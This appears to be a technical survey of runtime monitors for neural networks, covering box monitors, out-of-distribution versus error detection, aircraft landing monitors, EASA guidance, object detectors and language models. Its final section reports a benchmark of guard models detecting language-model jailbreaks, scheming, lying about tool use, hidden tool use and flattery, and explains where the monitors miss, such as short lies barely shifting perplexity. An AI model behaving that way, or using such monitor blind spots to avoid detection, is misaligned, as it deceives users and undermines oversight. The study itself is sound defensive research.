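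Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: boxes, the Mahalanobis distance, the softmax probability, energy, and the last two combined with ReAct, a method that clips unusually high neuron values. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall on errors, but not on novel images. An engineer who chose a monitor by how well it detects novel images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. However, the other five monitors used thresholds that maximized the F1 score, while the boxes had no threshold to adjust, so some of the boxes' high recall may come from stricter settings instead of better separation of errors from correct predictions.

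### Leaving out the network's training errors

Whether a monitor targets novelty or error also affects how an engineer builds it. A novelty detector should accept all the training data, including images that the network misclassifies, but an error detector has no reason to accept those images. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka left them out, as did Henzinger and colleagues, and Guérin and colleagues later measured the effect of excluding them.

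The ResNet-34 network misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but leaving out misclassified images raised the average recall of a box monitor without clustering from 75% to 77% across the 54 scenarios. Its average precision, the share of warnings that were for real errors, stayed at 68% after rounding, although a slight decline was statistically significant. The improvement is small but requires no extra computation during operation.

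### Reasons to keep novelty as a target

Measuring how many of a network's errors a monitor catches requires labelled images, which engineers can prepare only for conditions they have anticipated. A monitor's measured recall on errors is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in unforeseen conditions. Guérin and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that tests of error detection include OOD images.

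A second reason to detect novelty applies to systems with a limited operational design domain (ODD). Suppose engineers have tested a car only in dry weather, and it starts to snow. The network may still recognize every pedestrian in the first snowy frames, but the engineers have no evidence that it will continue to do so. The monitor needs to detect that the car has left its ODD, even while the network's predictions are right.

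Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, whose work Dario and colleagues cite on this point, combine both concerns. They start from three sets of inputs: the set $A$ that the monitor accepts, the set $H$ that belongs to the domain as people specify it, and the set $C$ on which the network is certain. A safe monitor should satisfy

$$A \subseteq H \quad\text{and}\quad A \subseteq C$$

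An engineer can check these conditions separately, because neither $H$ nor $C$ has to contain the other. The engineer also needs evidence that the network's error rate inside $A$ is below a chosen limit. Under this proposal, the monitor may still compute a novelty score, but the network's errors help determine whether the monitor's boundary is acceptable.

Proving these conditions formally is difficult, so Cheng and colleagues propose statistical tests. Testing the first condition requires images from outside the domain. A manufacturer could collect them by first selling the camera system as a driver assistance feature, which people use in all kinds of conditions, and recording data for a year. If a later upgrade offered automated driving in a restricted domain, the recordings would include images from outside it. If a monitor rejected all 299 frames in a random sample from outside the domain,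 the engineer could be 95% confident that it accepts at most 1% of such frames. But this result would apply only to conditions like those the fleet encountered.

The second condition requires a measure of certainty that doesn't rely on the network's own confidence, which can be too high. One option is to make small random changes to copies of an image and check the network's predictions on both the copies and the original.

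The domain must also be one the monitor can recognize. If engineers restrict a car to Munich, a standard OOD detector is unlikely to distinguish a street there from one in another German city. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend defining the domain by attributes such as the weather or features of pedestrians. Satellite positioning could enforce the city limits more easily than an image monitor.

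### Thresholds for unknown threats

Even a monitor with a good score needs a threshold, and engineers have to choose it before they know what the system will encounter. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether a threshold tuned without examples of a threat works against that threat. They used the same three familiar collections and nine kinds of threat as Guérin and colleagues, and likewise judged monitors by the errors they caught. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of images:

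- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They repeated this for 24 monitors, applying four methods (boxes, the Mahalanobis distance, the softmax probability and energy) to each of six networks. They used separate images for tuning and testing.

The result depends on what the tuning tries to maximize. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold that rejected every test image. This can happen when most predictions in the tuning set are wrong. If 90% are wrong, rejecting everything gives a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 95%. They tried two remedies. One was to balance the numbers of right and wrong predictions before computing F1, and the other was to maximize the geometric mean

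$$g = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. Rejecting everything makes the specificity zero, so $g$ is zero too.

Tuning with examples of the threat itself worked best. When engineers don't know the threat, tuning with familiar images alone is better than tuning with other threats, provided that the tuning maximizes $g$. This approach did significantly better on $g$ than the best method that used other threats, and the two did not differ significantly on F1. Familiar images can be used for tuning because the network misclassifies some of them.

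Adding examples of many threats didn't help. Dang and colleagues suggest that the threats are too different from one another. Some alter an image a great deal without changing the network's answer, while some attacks cause an error with changes too small to see. Mixing them spreads out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, which makes it harder to find a good threshold. Once the mix contained the eight other threats, adding the right one made no significant difference.

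These results cast doubt on evaluations that assume a good threshold is available. Lee and Kang's more reassuring results on tuning don't remove that doubt, because they are based on AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions, a common practice, also did worse on both F1 and $g$ than maximizing $g$, because it missed more errors. However, the tests by Dang and colleagues compare rankings, so they don't show how many more errors a monitor misses when the threat is unknown.

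### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues argue that a system needs separate monitors for three threats: inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD), inputs inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, and familiar inputs on which the network errs. Each kind of monitor is defined by the information it uses. An ODD monitor checks rules, often with data from other sensors. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor examines the input without using the network. Any monitor that uses the network's internal values or outputs is an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, and researchers should judge it by the errors it catches.

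Under this definition, monitors based on boxes, nearest neighbors, the Mahalanobis distance, energy or softmax thresholds are all OMS monitors, even though researchers usually test them on novel images. Dario and colleagues' practical reason for the change is that a monitor can't distinguish unusual internal values caused by an unusual image from those caused by the network mishandling an ordinary one.

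They tested the division on the runway-detection task whose ODD covers only part of its public training set. After removing the training images outside the ODD, they trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. In the test, each image passed through three monitors in turn:

1. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, for instance that it was at most 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by at most 10 degrees.
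2. The OOD monitor measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
3. The OMS monitor was a box monitor on the detector's last layer before the output, built only from correct detections.

An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it. A box matched if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together.

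Three measures describe the result, each as a share of all images. The safety gain is the share of images that the network gets wrong and the monitors reject, and the residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitors accept. These two add up to the network's error rate. The availability cost is the share of images that the network gets right but the monitors reject. The last column in the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of warnings that were for real errors.

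| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

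Random warnings would be correct about 20% of the time, so the ODD and OOD monitors barely beat chance at finding errors. The box monitor does almost twice as well as chance. Together, the three monitors catch 48% of the errors and reject 39% of the correct predictions.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the gain from combining them is close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors clearly don't just catch the same errors, but the combined gain is weak evidence for the division, because unrelated monitors would produce a similar one. If each of the three caught its share of the errors independently of the others, together they would catch 51%, slightly more than the actual 48%.

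A second experiment supports the division better. Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity, and compared the OOD and OMS monitors. The table gives some of the results, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Network errors | Errors missed by OOD monitor | Correct predictions rejected by OOD monitor | Errors missed by OMS monitor | Correct predictions rejected by OMS monitor |
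|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Fog, small | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Fog, large | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor missed far fewer errors under most corruptions, though not under medium frosted blur. It rejected every image with heavy noise. The box monitor rejected 46% of the correct predictions on these noisy images but only 6% of the errors, which is worse than warning at random. This is probably partly because the box monitor has nothing to check when noise keeps the detector from finding the runway.

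The fog results show why the choice of target matters. In heavy fog, the network was still right on 70.7% of the images, and the OOD monitor rejected 94% of those images. If the goal is to catch errors, those warnings are false alarms. But the ODD that Dario and colleagues wrote for this task requires clear daylight and excludes fog. Their ODD monitor couldn't enforce this rule because the dataset has no weather information. If the goal is to keep the system within its ODD, the OOD monitor was right to reject the foggy images.

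Dario and colleagues say that all three kinds of monitor reject too many correct predictions for safety-critical use. They suggest that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images, which are rare, but the monitors also rejected many correct predictions on ordinary test images.

### Checking for the features a prediction needs

Another landing monitor checks whether the network has found the features it needs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that locates the four corners of a runway, which a landing system can use to calculate the aircraft's position. On a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of meters.

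The transformer divides an image into 256 patches and computes a vector $z$ for each. Valentin and colleagues approximate each vector as a combination of a few learned directions $d_j$, called atoms:

$$z \approx \sum_{j=1}^{512} x_j d_j$$

At most eight of the 512 coefficients $x_j$ are nonzero for any patch. The training images come from four sources with different visual styles, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. Atoms that are active about equally often in all four sources count as content, such as a runway edge or a threshold marking, while those active mainly in one or two count as style, such as a simulator's textures. Each group contains half of the atoms by definition, but content atoms account for about 82% of the influence on the network's final step.

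To monitor an image, Valentin and colleagues first combine its patch vectors into one summary vector, giving more weight to the patches that the network relies on. They set $a_j$ to 1 if atom $j$ is active in this summary and to 0 otherwise, and compute

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability. The constant $b$ can't be positive, so the monitor favors rejection by default. The weights $\beta_j$ can't be negative, so an active atom can raise the trust score but never lower it. A novelty monitor instead accepts an input unless something looks unusual.

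Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on images cropped either to keep the runway in view or to leave all four of its corners outside the frame. The monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those selected were content atoms. It reached an AUROC of 96%, which measures how well it recognizes that the runway is in view. The researchers had trained the monitor on both kinds of crop, so this test also involved a threat that was known in advance.

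Valentin and colleagues call their method out-of-model-scope detection, by which they mean detecting inputs that lack the features the network needs, not inputs on which it errs. Their test doesn't show whether the monitor would warn when the runway is visible but the network misplaces its corners. Such a warning would be useful because the network's error on test images averaged 4.4 pixels with a median of 1.9, so a minority of images had much larger errors.

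### What the European regulator asks for

Valentin and colleagues designed their monitor to meet guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to their summary, the guidance calls for monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Dario and colleagues divide the monitoring differently, assigning both the output and the internal values to OMS monitors.

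EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue dates from March 2024, describes its contents as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance. EASA nevertheless uses it as the basis for developing formal rules. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. It published a proposed third issue of the guidance in June 2026.

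In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that regulators can put to companies. One is how a company will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behavior once a system is in use. Others concern the limits of the operational domain and what the system should not be used for. These questions cover both novelty and error, so a company that monitors only for novelty or only for error would leave some unanswered.

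The 2024 guidance also sets requirements for explaining a system's outputs to pilots and other users, starting with systems that help people make decisions. Explanations must be clear and let users judge whether a decision is appropriate, and they should be concise when time is short. An ODD monitor can report that the aircraft has rolled too far, but a pilot can't tell from a high novelty score what is wrong. Valentin and colleagues see an advantage for their monitor here because it can report which content atoms are missing, but engineers would still have to translate the atoms into terms pilots understand.

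*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's guidance sets objectives but doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting them, so the developer chooses the method.

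## Whether enclosing monitors work on object detectors and language models

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, but an object detector can report twenty objects in one image, and each detection can be right or wrong. Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* when they applied their Gaussian intervals to PolyYolo, a detector trained on German street scenes. An image with a car and a pedestrian would contribute to the intervals of both classes. The pedestrian may affect only a few neurons, and which ones depends on where the pedestrian stands, so the pedestrian intervals would mostly describe the rest of the street.

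They therefore dropped the classes and gave one verdict per image, based on the share of neurons outside their intervals. This takes only one check, but it can easily miss a small unknown object. If the values are Gaussian, about 5% of neurons fall outside a two-sigma interval on an ordinary image. An animal that affects 1% of the neurons can raise the share outside by at most one percentage point.

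*BAM* (2024), a box monitor for detectors, gives every detected object its own feature vector and verdict. This is straightforward in Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then processes the features inside each one. YOLO detectors predict all objects in a single pass, so it is less clear which neuron values belong to which object. *BAM* only outlines a solution for YOLO, which divides the image into a grid and would need one monitor for each cell.

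### Boxes on a YOLO detector

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tested the box monitor on YOLOv10. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which here means confident detections of a known class where the image shows something else, such as a horse reported as a pedestrian. They used one detector trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and another trained on the driving scenes of BDD100K.

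They also retrained both detectors with about 2,000 images of unknown objects that resemble known ones, teaching the detectors to treat these unknown objects as background. The table gives the number of hallucinations in 2,000 novel images, half near and half far.

| Detector | Original | With nearest-neighbor monitor | Retrained | Retrained, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 |
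| BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |

Retraining removed more hallucinations than the monitor did, but it lowered the detector's accuracy on known objects by about one percentage point. Combining retraining with the monitor worked best.

Wu and colleagues used nearest neighbors here because that method had done slightly better than boxes. The next table gives the share of hallucinations that each monitor missed on the retrained detectors, with each threshold set to accept 95% of detections on familiar images.

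| Detector and novel images | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Boxes | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, near | 76.1% | 66.6% | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| PASCAL-VOC, far | 76.3% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 60.3% |
| BDD100K, near | 87.2% | 75.9% | 78.2% | 69.9% |
| BDD100K, far | 81.2% | 91.8% | 75.3% | 67.1% |

Boxes perform about as well as the statistical scores, but every monitor misses about half or more of the hallucinations. The BDD100K results also rest on few cases. Only 133 hallucinations remained in the near images after retraining, so the gap between boxes and nearest neighbors on those images is 11 detections. Wu and colleagues also report results for two other kinds of detector, but their BDD100K figures are identical to four decimal places, so at least one set must be wrong.

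Unusual members of known classes raise the monitors' miss rates. Some birds in PASCAL-VOC have such rare shapes or colors that they score as more novel than most unknown objects, and accepting them requires a loose threshold. Leaving such objects out of the familiar test data reduced the boxes' miss rate on the original PASCAL-VOC detector from 53.1% to 44.8%. But the excluded objects belong to known classes, so the stricter threshold would reject more than 5% of known objects in operation. The hallucination counts for the retrained detectors with a monitor match the miss rates measured without the unusual objects. With those objects included, 150 hallucinations would remain on BDD100K instead of 127.

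A 5% false-alarm rate is also less acceptable in a detector than in a classifier. The BDD100K detector makes nearly 200,000 detections in 10,000 test images, or about 20 per image. A monitor that rejects 5% of them raises about one warning per image, or about ten per second at ten frames per second.

### Faults in the standard benchmark

The usual test for these monitors counts every detection on a novel image as an error, which is fair only if no novel image contains a known object. Wu and colleagues used a detector that recognizes more than 500 classes to check the 1,852 test images taken from OpenImages, a large public photo collection. They found 220 known objects in 104 of the images, making up about 13% of all detections. When a monitor correctly accepted one of these objects, such as a car, the test counted it as a miss. This raised the measured miss rate by 9.9 percentage points for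 PASCAL-VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) confirmed the fault by inspecting the images by hand. They found people, parts of people and dining tables, all of which belong to known classes. Some of the tables had been missed because the labels listed only the cutlery, glasses and food on them.

Conversely, Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the familiar images in BDD100K and 8.7% of those in PASCAL-VOC contain an unknown object. If the detector labels a camel as a horse and the monitor rejects the detection, the test counts this correct rejection as a false alarm, which pushes the threshold in the wrong direction.

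Correcting the labels doesn't help with objects that the detector ignores. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K detected nothing in 59% of the OpenImages test images. A monitor that gives one verdict per detection has nothing to check there, and the usual measures leave those images out. When Montoya and colleagues counted the unknown objects themselves, they found that the monitors correctly flagged about 14% of those that resembled known classes and, depending on the kind of monitor, 3% to 9% of the least similar ones. They tested only statistical monitors, but a box monitor on the same detections would have the same limit.

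For classifiers, images close to the training data are usually the hardest to recognize as novel. An object detector is more likely to mistake an unknown object for a known one when the two look alike, but it is also more likely to detect the object at all, which gives the monitor a chance to reject it.

### Ranking detections against similar ones

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (November 2026), Lee, Park and Kang proposed a statistical alternative that accounts for the detector's bounding box. They observed that novelty scores depend on the box's size and on whether it touches the edge of the image. A single threshold therefore rejects too many known objects of some sizes and too few unknown objects of others.

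They illustrate this with an artificial example. Familiar objects have an average novelty score of 10 in small bounding boxes and 0 in large ones, unknown objects score 2 higher at either size, and all scores have a standard deviation of 1. Comparing objects of the same size gives an AUROC of 92%. When all sizes share one ranking, half of the pairs mix a small object with a large one, and the small one scores higher whether or not it is unknown. The unknown object is the small one in only half of these mixed pairs, so half are ranked correctly and the AUROC falls to the average of 92% and 50%, or 71%.

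Their monitor, PLUM, works in four steps:

1. It averages the detector's features inside the bounding box and scales the result to length one.
2. It computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average.
3. It subtracts the part of the distance that the size of the bounding box predicts.
4. It ranks the result among reference detections with the same size level and the same contact with the image edge.

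The fourth step is conformal calibration within groups. If a new familiar detection is exchangeable with the reference detections in its group, the false-alarm rate is at most α in every group, not just on average.

With one ranking for all detections and α = 5%, the false-alarm rate on BDD100K ranged from 0% to 36.6% across groups. PLUM narrowed this range to 2.6% to 5.8%. Some groups can exceed 5% because the bound doesn't strictly apply when the reference detections come from training images and objects in one image aren't independent.

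| AUROC | PASCAL-VOC, COCO | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 83.2% | 81.4% | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0% | 55.4% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| Nearest neighbors | 84.7% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| PLUM | 91.5% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% |

COCO is another photo collection that supplies novel images. Part of the 94.5% comes from differences in photographic style. Lee and colleagues also scored random bounding boxes that contained no detected object, for which a monitor of objects should have an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC was 73.5% for PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, and within six points of 50% in the other three comparisons.

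The choice of layer matters as much as the ranking. On PASCAL-VOC, PLUM's average AUROC was 93.0% when it used the last of the detector's general image-processing layers, but 65.0% when it used the layer just before the output. Lee and colleagues reason that the later layers can discard the information that distinguishes an unknown object. Box monitors usually watch those later layers.

Lee and colleagues didn't compare PLUM with a box monitor, so no test shows which detects more. The two are compatible, because the fourth step could also rank detections by how far a box must grow to contain their feature vectors.

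### Boxes around a language model's training questions

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies box monitors to language models that developers have fine-tuned for a specialty. Such a model may answer questions from other fields fluently but unreliably, and the monitor is meant to filter them out. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, alongside it, so that the layer computes

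$$y = Wx + BAx$$

Fine-tuning changes only these added matrices, called the adapter, and the monitor takes its feature vectors from the adapter layers.

The boxes need one preparation that image monitors don't. People can ask the same question in many ways, and a rewording could move the feature vector out of its box. During fine-tuning, an extra term in the training loss therefore keeps the vectors of a question and its paraphrases close together. The developer then runs the fine-tuning questions through the model, groups their vectors with k-means, and draws a box around each group. If neuron $i$ has minimum $a_i$, maximum $b_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ within a group, the widened box allows values in

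$$[a_i - \Delta\sigma_i,\; b_i + \Delta\sigma_i]$$

The monitor rejects a question whose vector lies outside every box. The developer calibrates Δ to a target acceptance rate of 95%, as with a statistical threshold.

In the toy data from Henzinger and colleagues, Δ = 1 widens the single box to [−0.016, 0.056] × [0.229, 0.431], which just contains the vector (0.05, 0.43). Unlike the original box, the margin depends on all the recorded vectors. If the engineer recorded 95 more inputs at (0.02, 0.33), the box would need a Δ of 4.2 to contain (0.05, 0.43). A group with a single vector has a standard deviation of zero, so its box remains a point however large Δ is.

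The evidence is thin. The experiments in *LoRA-BAM* used one model with 0.5 billion parameters, sets of 100 questions and few random seeds. If a monitor rejected 90 of 100 questions from an unfamiliar field, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 82% to 95%. Models in use today are far larger, and a test on one small model can't show whether boxes would separate familiar from unfamiliar questions as well in larger ones.

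### Which guarantees carry over

The basic guarantee of enclosure also holds for object detectors and language models. If the monitor gives a warning, the vector is not in the record, whether it describes a digit, a pedestrian or a medical question.

The false-alarm bounds carry over less well. For a single box around $n = 10{,}000$ held-out questions, with $d = 1{,}000$ watched neurons, the bound of $2d/(n+1)$ is 20%. Questions are also grouped in conversations, and objects in scenes, so the recorded vectors aren't independent. Twenty cars in one parking lot provide less evidence about new cars than twenty cars in different places.

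Robustness is harder to prove for text than for images. Cheng's lemma covers changes of at most Δ to each input value, but a paraphrase replaces and reorders words. Training on paraphrases makes warnings on paraphrased inputs rarer but does not rule them out. A proof about the later layers would also need a formula for unsafe outputs, which an engineer can write for a steering angle but nobody has for a deceptive answer.

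### Novelty and harm in language models

A fine-tuned language model can still answer many questions outside its specialty correctly because it learned from a huge body of text before fine-tuning, whereas a classifier cannot correctly label a class it doesn't know. Novelty is therefore weaker evidence of a problem in a language model, and a harmful answer may look ordinary.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much novelty detection helps. Developers often use a guard model, a second language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, but it may not recognize kinds of harm missing from its training data. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehavior, then tested them on those seven.

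They added two novelty scores to the guard's score: the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's internal values from those of safe training conversations, and perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the words of a text. They weighted the novelty scores as heavily as possible without reducing detection of familiar kinds of harm, and set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught with a 9-billion-parameter model. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

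| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
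| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven novel kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages are higher (38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both scores) because they include the familiar kinds. Detection improved with model size for all these methods, but adding novelty detection helped more. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard with novelty detection matched or outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard without it.

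Both scores were nearly useless for detecting lies about tools and insecure code. Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a short lie barely changes it. If 10 of 500 words have a log-probability of −8 and the rest −2, the average falls only from −2 to −2.12. Training the guard on six of the seven kinds of misbehavior helped it recognize hidden tool use and scheming, but on most of the others it did little better than separate guards each trained on one extra kind.

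None of the monitors in this benchmark used boxes, so it doesn't show whether enclosure would do better than a Mahalanobis distance. Any novelty monitor, however, faces the problem of flagging harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance cut this to 7.6% without reducing detection. Developers can make this correction only for kinds of harmless input they have already come across, and someone has to check that those inputs are harmless.
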